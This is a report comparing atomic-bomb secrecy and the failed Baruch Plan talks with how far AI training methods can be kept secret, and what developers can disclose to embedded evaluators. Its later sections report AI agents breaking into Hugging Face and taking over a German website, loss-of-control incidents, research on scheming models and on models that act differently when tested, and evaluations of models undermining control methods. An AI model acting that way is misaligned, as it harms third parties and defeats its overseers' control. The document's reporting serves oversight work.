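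| Mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases them all, apart from safe ones | The Authority owns the dangerous ones, and private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at a date still to be agreed | Destroyed only after control is in place | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | A clear warning, with the response left open | Punishment that no country can veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

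Gromyko also proposed one UN committee to exchange scientific information and another to check that countries kept to the ban. His plan resembled the system that Lilienthal's consultants had studied first and rejected. Under it, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building any. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think that the Soviet government expected a refusal and wanted propaganda, and perhaps information about the American project.

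In December 1946 the commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention in effect killed the plan, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council and no system of control would work without Soviet participation.

### Why the talks failed

Baruch's terms are the easiest explanation to test. Summerscales writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. He overstates the contrast between the two when he describes the first as relying on trust and the second on enforcement. The consultants wanted clear warnings and plants spread among rival countries because they did not want to rely on anyone's good faith. They said nothing about punishment, and Baruch added terms for it that were bound to offend the Soviet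 Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the veto probably did not matter strategically, because the only real punishment for a major power was war, and other countries could threaten war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch therefore spent much of the negotiation defending a rule against it that would have added little to American security. Other parts of his plan differed less from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan than they seem to. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey of Soviet resources as a hidden American veto, since the United States could receive the information and then stop, but the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had also put raw materials first.

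Stalin's plans are a stronger explanation. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, seven months before the consultants finished. Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. If so, the plan had little to attract him. An Authority that owned all the uranium would have meant abandoning his project while the Americans kept their experience of building bombs. Officials may have been interested in the March report even if Stalin was never ready to accept it. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that evidence about Soviet decisions is thinner than evidence about American ones, but the Soviet project continued throughout the talks.

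The order of the steps would have been a serious problem even for two governments that wanted an agreement. Suppose each side has to give up ten units of security and will walk away if it ever falls more than two units behind the other. They can finish by taking turns giving up one unit at a time. But if a step requires one side to give up five units at once, the agreement will fail there unless the other side gives up something large at the same time.

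The United States could easily release its scientific information in stages, and Acheson's committee had described four points for doing so. Soviet territory was much harder to open in stages, because the first thorough survey could have given American planners the locations they would need to bomb the mines and plants. The United States also had a step it could not divide, because destroying its last few bombs would end the monopoly that protected it if the Soviet Union cheated.

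Bush and Groves's idea of storing material unassembled might have brought the American and Soviet positions closer. It would have reduced the danger of surprise attack early on, while the United States kept the material and opened its stocks to inspection. Baruch and Gromyko concentrated instead on when to destroy the bombs and how to punish violations, so the talks never tested the idea of releasing information in stages.

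Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, partly over the Soviet system itself. At Potsdam, Stimson doubted that any control organisation could work if it depended on a dictatorship with a secret police, but by September he favoured a direct offer to Moscow. Robert Patterson, who was standing in for him, told Truman that he thoroughly agreed (Patterson, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*). Truman took the question to the United Nations instead. Oppenheimer later criticised the decision to rely on UN meetings rather than talks with Soviet leaders at the highest level. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was a "most essential part of a true answer", but he thought Americans should also examine their own conduct, including their habit of calling for openness while guarding their secrets.

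The Canadian spy scandal, which exposed Nunn May, broke while the consultants were at work. It strengthened the argument for their plan, because it showed that secrecy was already failing and that disclosure would do less harm than people thought. But it weakened the plan politically by making Soviet promises look worthless, and it helped to produce the Atomic Energy Act. While American diplomats were offering to share information at the UN, Congress was making the same kind of information secret by default. The scandal was one of several shocks that winter and spring, along with a quarrel over Soviet troops in Iran and Churchill's speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe, so nobody can say how much damage it did alone.

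Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks' failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They write that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and, much like the Soviet Union, was negotiating only for propaganda. They also warn against learning too much from a single case, since one large shock might have changed the outcome. Even so, it is hard to find one change that would have rescued the talks. If Baruch had accepted the veto, Stalin would still have wanted a bomb, and even if Stalin had been willing to open his mines, Truman would still have had to persuade Congress to share the secrets it had just voted to protect.

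## How long can AI training methods be kept secret?

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted to control uranium because they expected the knowledge behind the bomb to spread whatever governments did. The leading AI developers are trying to stop their own knowledge from spreading. They sell access to their models around the world but publish little about their training methods.

### What developers publish and withhold

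Companies now produce most notable AI models. In 2025 they most often released them through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model while its weights stay on the developer's computers. They also rarely share their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index.

Developers publish long documents about new models, known as system cards or model cards, but these mostly cover what a model can do and how the company tested it for risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 lists the model's training data sources as public information on the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a similar list and describes the mixture as proprietary. A rival learns very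 little from these lists because it needs to know the proportions, the filtering and the training settings.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

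Part of the fall occurred because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set a higher standard for several questions and scored four of the companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

AI companies used to publish much more. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in an open paper in 2017. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Google was also late that year with its technical report on Gemini 2.5,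 and Meta published none for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek's papers on its models V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) describe the architecture, the chip-hours used, the main training steps and some approaches that failed.

Like most companies that release model weights, DeepSeek was far less open about its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has released a model with its weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible. Companies have legal as well as competitive reasons to avoid it. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a detailed list of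 training data could help others sue.

### How AI secrets get out

The atomic bomb involved five kinds of secret: its feasibility, the scientific principle, the design, the industrial process and tacit knowledge. AI has a counterpart to each, but some become known much faster than others.

When a developer releases a product, its rivals learn that such a product can be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. The company hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. But it did announce that the ability came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and that results kept improving with more of it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open-weight model of this type. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares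 models on machine-learning tasks, finds that R1 did not fully catch up. Still, R1 arrived much faster than the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, which took more than a year. Governments had no proof that an atomic bomb would work until Hiroshima, whereas AI companies let their rivals test a working product within months of building it.

Once rivals know that something works, they can look for the principle themselves. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a method similar to DeepSeek's within days of the R1 paper. Both companies rewarded their models mainly for correct answers to problems that a computer could check, and neither used the more elaborate techniques that many researchers had expected to need. Turner and von Weizsäcker similarly reached the idea of plutonium within weeks of each other in 1940, although the two Chinese teams may have heard the same rumours.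 Either way, OpenAI could no longer keep the principle secret after DeepSeek and Moonshot had published it.

The closest thing to a bomb's design is the detailed recipe for a model, which includes the mix of data, the order of training steps and the settings. A rival can get some of the benefit without the recipe through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled R1 from o1, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* recounts, and DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. Both accusations come from competitors with commercial reasons to make them. But distillation clearly works, and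 any developer that sells access to a model is exposed to it. The copier gets some of the model's abilities but not the method, so it has to copy again when the next model comes out.

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files in 2022 and 2023. They described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not the recipe for a particular model. He pasted the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness that Google did not detect the copying when it happened, and that Ding attracted suspicion only through other careless acts, such as starting a company in China. More careful thieves may go undetected.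 But nobody has shown publicly that Ding's files improved any Chinese model, and files about running huge clusters of chips are most useful to someone who has the chips.

Tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to steal, but a company can easily acquire it by hiring people who have it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which students usually learn by working alongside experienced researchers. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta, whose Llama 4 had disappointed, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals with very large pay offers. It released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April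 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives Muse Spark 155.1 on its index of model capability, compared with 155.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 156.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both released in the previous three months. Meta also had enormous computing resources, so hiring does not fully explain the result. Still, a rich company took less than a year to catch up, legally, with rivals that publish almost nothing about their training.

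### What a four-month gap measures

In a 29 May 2026 study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines results from many tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

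Epoch's own data show why it would be a mistake to treat four months as the time a secret lasts. The compute figures below are estimates, and Epoch marks those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
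| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

OpenAI apparently used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V3.2, so some of the difference between the models would remain even if OpenAI published everything it knew. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released two days before GPT-5, scored 9 points lower, even though OpenAI had access to all its own methods when it trained both. A gap as large as Epoch's average can therefore come from a smaller training budget and a decision about what to give away.

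The same table shows how much methods matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points more than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. It came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, if the estimate of Grok 4's compute is anywhere near right. DeepSeek could not have done this with the methods of 2023.

Release decisions also distort the gap. A closed developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, which makes its lead look shorter than it is. The best open-weight model may not be the best model a rival has. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through an API.

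Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on. That would put the lag nearer to eight months. It also cautions that the outside companies that run open-weight models for private tests sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch's measurements are also imprecise. Its range for Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, is 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap being measured.

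### How much time a secret buys

A secret lasts only until a rival finds the quickest way around it. Take an invented case in which a developer releases a model that uses a new training method. A rival would need 12 months to rediscover the method, would get a leak after 6, or could distil the model's abilities after 4. The secret then buys at most

min(12, 6, 4) = 4 months.

If the rival needs another three months to use what it has learned, its model arrives after seven months. But it would have needed those three months even if the developer had published the method on the first day, so secrecy accounts for only four of the seven.

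In this example, better security against spies gains nothing by itself, because the rival would still distil the model after 4 months even if the developer delayed the leak from 6 months to 24. Blocking distillation alone would gain two months, because the rival would then get the method from the leak at 6 months. The developer would have to deal with both to get the full 12 months.

Distillation helps a rival copy a model's abilities more than it helps the rival learn the training method. A rival that wants to understand and improve the method has to wait six months for it to leak.

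The timing of the release also matters. If the developer uses the model internally for five months before selling it, distillation cannot start until the release and finishes in month nine. A spy does not have to wait, so the method still leaks in month six, and espionage is now the quickest route. Espionage therefore matters most for methods behind models that are not yet on sale.

### Three inferences from the bomb

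Aschenbrenner argues for guarding algorithms partly because he believes that withholding the graphite result doomed the German bomb. The evidence for that is weak, because the German army rejected graphite even after learning of Bothe's error. His argument could still apply to AI, since a secret is especially valuable when it would correct a rival's mistake. But a company that wrongly gives up on a method today may soon see a competitor sell a model that uses it, whereas Bothe had no graphite reactor to look at. The mistakes most likely to last are those that no product reveals, such as spending months on an approach that others have already tried and abandoned. When DeepSeek published its failures, it gave away some of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes.

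In Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. If they defended their algorithmic secrets, he thought the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. If they did not, he expected them to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, which trail by months rather than years.

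This gap of a few months is consistent with the leaks Aschenbrenner predicted, but it is just as consistent with distillation, rediscovery and DeepSeek's own research, and a successful theft would leave no public trace. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the laboratories never adopted the security he asked for. Even so, the gap is evidence that ordinary commercial secrecy does not protect a lead of years.

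He argues that much better secrecy is practical because only a few dozen people at a company need the full details of a breakthrough. To show that private firms can keep secrets, he cites trading firms, where an employee could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. Unlike trading firms, however, AI companies sell access to the systems they build, and their rivals can buy it.

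Secrecy also slows research. Aschenbrenner considers a case in which security measures slow it by 10 per cent, and thinks the security is worth the delay. A developer slowed by that much loses 1.2 months of progress a year. It loses little ground to a rival that depends on stolen ideas, because the rival slows down too. But a rival that does its own research at full speed would erase a four-month lead in a little over three years.

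Ord instead infers from Soviet espionage that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. The dates fit this estimate reasonably well. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow two or three months after the British finished it, and news of the plutonium route arrived about two years after American chemists first isolated plutonium.

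Those results come from one unusually successful intelligence service, though. German and Japanese spies seem to have learned almost nothing about the bomb. Ord raises this objection himself and accepts that Soviet success may have depended on special conditions, such as sympathetic communists in British and American universities. He still guesses that spying will remain very effective. His range is best read as the time a determined and well-connected spy service needs to obtain a secret, rather than how quickly secrets reach everyone. It also doesn't include the time a rival takes to benefit from a secret. Soviet officials did nothing with the MAUD summary for about a year.

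Ord uses the estimate to argue that developers cannot put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it. This conclusion holds despite the doubts about espionage, because DeepSeek followed o1 in four months, near the short end of Ord's range, and nobody has shown that it needed espionage to do so.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* claims that theft matters more if AI progress depends on new ideas than if it depends on using existing methods with much more compute. In the second case, AI has no equivalent of the implosion design for a spy to steal.

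Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the best available test. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b log C + period + developer + model

where y is the score, C is training compute and a and b are constants. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the model term captures whatever is left. On their estimate, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69.

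Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models. The compute used for the top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5. Companies' own methods mattered much more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Efficiency varied so much even within one company that luck and experiment must play a large part.

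These results suggest that stolen ideas would help a company with little compute build a good small model, but would not put it at the frontier. But they probably understate the value of ideas. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models like o1 were still new. The compute formula includes only a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so it leaves out much of the reinforcement learning behind those models. And if a new method let developers make good use of far more compute, the equation would attribute most of the gain to compute.

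The argument from scale also applies to stolen ideas but not to stolen weights. If compute makes a model good, a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all that compute without paying for it. The more progress depends on scale, the more valuable the weights become compared with the method.

### Compute and uranium

A shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb more than a shortage of information did, and compute looks like the equivalent limit for AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China for this reason. Aschenbrenner estimates that the restrictions increase the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold.

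Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one way. Prospectors soon broke Groves's near-monopoly on uranium by finding new deposits, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. A country that wants its own supply has to spend years building factories and acquiring the skills.

In other ways, the control over chips is looser. A company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, while the Soviet Union had to have its uranium in its own reactors. Chips are also reusable, so a developer can train one model after another on the same machines. And while a bomb won't explode without a minimum amount of fissile material, a developer with a tenth of the compute still gets a model, though a weaker or later one.

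Better methods also make a limit on compute less effective over time. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score, and found that the compute needed for such a model fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers in about two years. Restricting compute can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier while the frontier keeps moving, but it only delays the rival in reaching any fixed level of ability or acquiring a particular dangerous one.

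The stolen design for an implosion bomb similarly helped the Soviet Union make the most of scarce plutonium. Implosion compresses the fissile material, and the amount a bomb needs falls with the square of the material's density, so doubling the density cuts the requirement to a quarter. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that limits on chips and on AI know-how might likewise reinforce each other. To illustrate with the figures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute could make up the whole shortage with a stolen method that was 16 times as efficient. A government that restricts chips but leaves training methods unprotected may therefore be undoing part of its own policy.

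### Where the comparison breaks down

A spy could give Moscow the design of a bomb but not the bomb itself, whereas a model's weights are a file that anyone with unrestricted access can copy. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have proposed five levels of security for weights, according to AI Frontiers. The highest would have to stop the best state hackers, who might combine online attacks with bribery, tampered hardware and a physical raid. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that this level would affect only the small groups working directly with a frontier model's weights, because most staff do not need them. He also said that nobody yet has a reliable way to stop attackers from extracting secrets from a system connected to the internet.

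AI companies have to give customers access to their models to make money, whereas the American government kept its few bombs in storage and would have earned nothing by showing them. A company that didn't release its model would be safe from distillation but would have no customers to pay for the next one.

The work also takes place in private firms, which have much less power over their staff than Groves had. They cannot make researchers live at a guarded site like Los Alamos, and an engineer who dislikes the rules can join a competitor. The penalties for spying on a company are lower than for spying on a weapons project, so money may tempt people whom the risk of execution would have deterred. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds nationalism and a belief in open-source software as possible motives. It also notes that the Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan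 Project's workforce, so a company could lose its secrets through only a few disloyal employees.

Strict vetting could reduce that risk, but it might also drive away the people a project most needs. AI Frontiers cites one count in which nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

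Finally, no event has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear fission. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but these range from misuse to ordinary malfunctions, and researchers still disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Fear of a German bomb helped Breit persuade American physicists to accept secrecy in 1940, but AI developers in Beijing, Paris and San Francisco share no comparable fear. They withhold their methods mainly to make money, and a company that expects to gain more from publishing, as DeepSeek apparently did, can reveal methods that others are keeping secret.

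## What can AI rivals disclose without giving away their training methods?

AI developers could use the three tests that Groves and his colleagues applied to the Smyth Report in 1945, and disclose a fact if it is already known, is fairly obvious, or has no real bearing on making the technology. Much of what the public needs to know would pass, because people can learn what a model does, or what it has done wrong, without learning how to train it. But some of the best evidence about whether a model is safe comes from its training, and a developer can hardly publish that evidence without helping its rivals.

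### Kokotajlo's case for disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the AI Futures Project's essay against training AGI in secret. In April 2025 he guessed that companies usually told the public about a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected them to wait longer once they had AGI, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and a government shutdown, and could meanwhile use the system to automate their own research.

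During that time a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to act on, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system with goals its makers had neither intended nor noticed. Even if the system did what they wanted, a tiny group would control it and might be tempted to use it to take power. At Los Alamos, somebody at least knew the physics that the chemists at Oak Ridge lacked. With a new AI system, nobody may know which mistake to look for, so the number of people looking matters more.

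Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would speed up the race. He changed his mind when he decided that rivals would race about as hard whatever anyone announced. He still wanted companies to keep their weights out of terrorists' hands. He proposed that once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, the company should publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. It should also publish a safety case, a document arguing that its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He estimated that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

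Rivals and thieves can read anything disclosed to the public. Competitors could learn from a table of internal scores what is possible, and spies could learn which company to break into. If ten thousand researchers had access to a model, any of them could try to distil it or have their password stolen. Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure has downsides but thinks people exaggerate them. He argues that the Chinese government will probably find out anyway, and that a safety case would not help it to race faster.

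That answer is fair for a government with a large intelligence service, but weaker for an ordinary competitor in San Francisco or Paris, which may learn far less from spying and would find the published table useful. It also holds only if a safety case can be persuasive without describing the training method. How much a developer loses by disclosing therefore depends on exactly what it discloses.

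### Five kinds of information

Outsiders need to know that a dangerous capability exists before somebody uses it against them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview disrupted cybersecurity around the world, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites it as evidence that such models threaten finance and infrastructure. The people who defend banks and power grids needed to know what the model could do, but not how Anthropic had trained it. Rivals do learn that a capability is possible when a developer announces it, as they did with o1. But a developer that plans to sell a model in four months gives them at most four months' extra notice by announcing it today. Announcing a system that the developer means to keep for its own use helps rivals more, because no product would have revealed it.

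Information about incidents is the easiest to disclose. Victims need it to repair the damage, and other developers need it to check whether their own systems could do the same. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to it, which they can do only because the details are public.

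Developers do not always disclose incidents promptly. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that, while OpenAI dealt with the Hugging Face attack, it kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An account of an incident mostly exposes weak containment and monitoring, which the developer can fix before it publishes the details, so it usually has little reason other than embarrassment for a long delay.

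Evaluation results matter to customers, regulators and anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release. A score on a hacking test reveals almost nothing about training, but the evidence behind some other results reveals a great deal. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

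Anthropic's concern was reasonable, since an assessment of how a company speeds up its research has to examine that research. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who see only the conclusion cannot choose between those interpretations and have to trust METR's judgement. They are still much better off than Bush and Conant, who had to argue with Groves about uranium when nobody independent had seen his evidence.

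Other developers need safety techniques more than anyone else does. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivals can adopt a safety innovation once somebody publishes it. Suppose that five developers each run a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident, and one of them invents a technique that halves the risk. The chance of at least one accident falls from 9.6 to 8.7 per cent if the inventor keeps the technique secret, but to 4.9 per cent if all five use it.

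But many safety techniques are steps in training. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Readers learn something about both how well the safeguard works and how OpenAI trains its models.

Deciding what to disclose is hard when a technique makes models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also made the models much more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had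 175 billion. Anyone who published the technique for its safety benefit would also have given rivals the commercial benefit.

In the five-developer example, publishing such a technique would still reduce the total risk unless the added capability raised each rival's remaining risk from 1 per cent back above 2 per cent. That would be a large increase for one technique to cause, but a developer could not measure either risk with any confidence and has a commercial reason to overestimate the harm of publishing. An outside evaluator could at least judge whether the safety claim justified keeping the technique secret.

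Few members of the public need the training method itself, and rivals would gain more from it than from anything else on this list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called this an excellent sign. Such figures can show how fast a developer's models are improving without revealing how the developer improves them.

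But evaluators may need to know the training method even if the public doesn't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before it is released, and may behave differently when it recognises a test. The third test of 1945 therefore gives the wrong result here, because facts about training bear directly on making a model and, for the same reason, can be the best evidence of what might be wrong with it.

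### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed a way around this on 12 September 2026. Each leading developer would give a team of outsiders roughly the same access as its own employees. These embedded evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

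Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to the redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

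Anthropic limits what even this team can learn about its architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will try to share details when the stakes justify it. METR's team also works apart from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This is compartmentalisation, but unlike the people who worked under Groves, the evaluators know what they cannot see and can tell the public when it matters.

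OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

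Several researchers thought this fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo Research's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors but agreed that they lack employee-level access.

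The restriction on conversations seems more serious than the limits on documents. Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge by going there and asking what the workers planned to do. A rule requiring him to notify the Army before speaking to a chemist might have stopped him from finding out. OpenAI has a fair interest in knowing who is passing on its secrets, but it could protect those secrets by reviewing what assessors publish instead of supervising whom they talk to.

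| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | Main limits | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | At work since October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish | Review announced in October |
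| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records of flagged behaviour | No internal Slack; free conversation only with approved staff | Four-month pilot announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | No internal Slack | Two assessments announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | No internal Slack | Assessment announced |
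| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | No internal Slack; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Work announced, with some findings to be public |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever each company agrees to show | No common auditor or method | A voluntary promise |

Goodfire's task is a current example of the hard case. Its researchers will look inside models during training to help find faults and to check alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. A fault that makes a model less safe may also make it less capable, so OpenAI could gain commercially from the same work. The two companies will have to decide together which findings would help a competitor.

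The companies still choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts. Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that the most valuable information is often also relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redaction. Six evaluators under contract could also leak secrets, but they add little to the risk from a company's own researchers, who know more and can take jobs with competitors.

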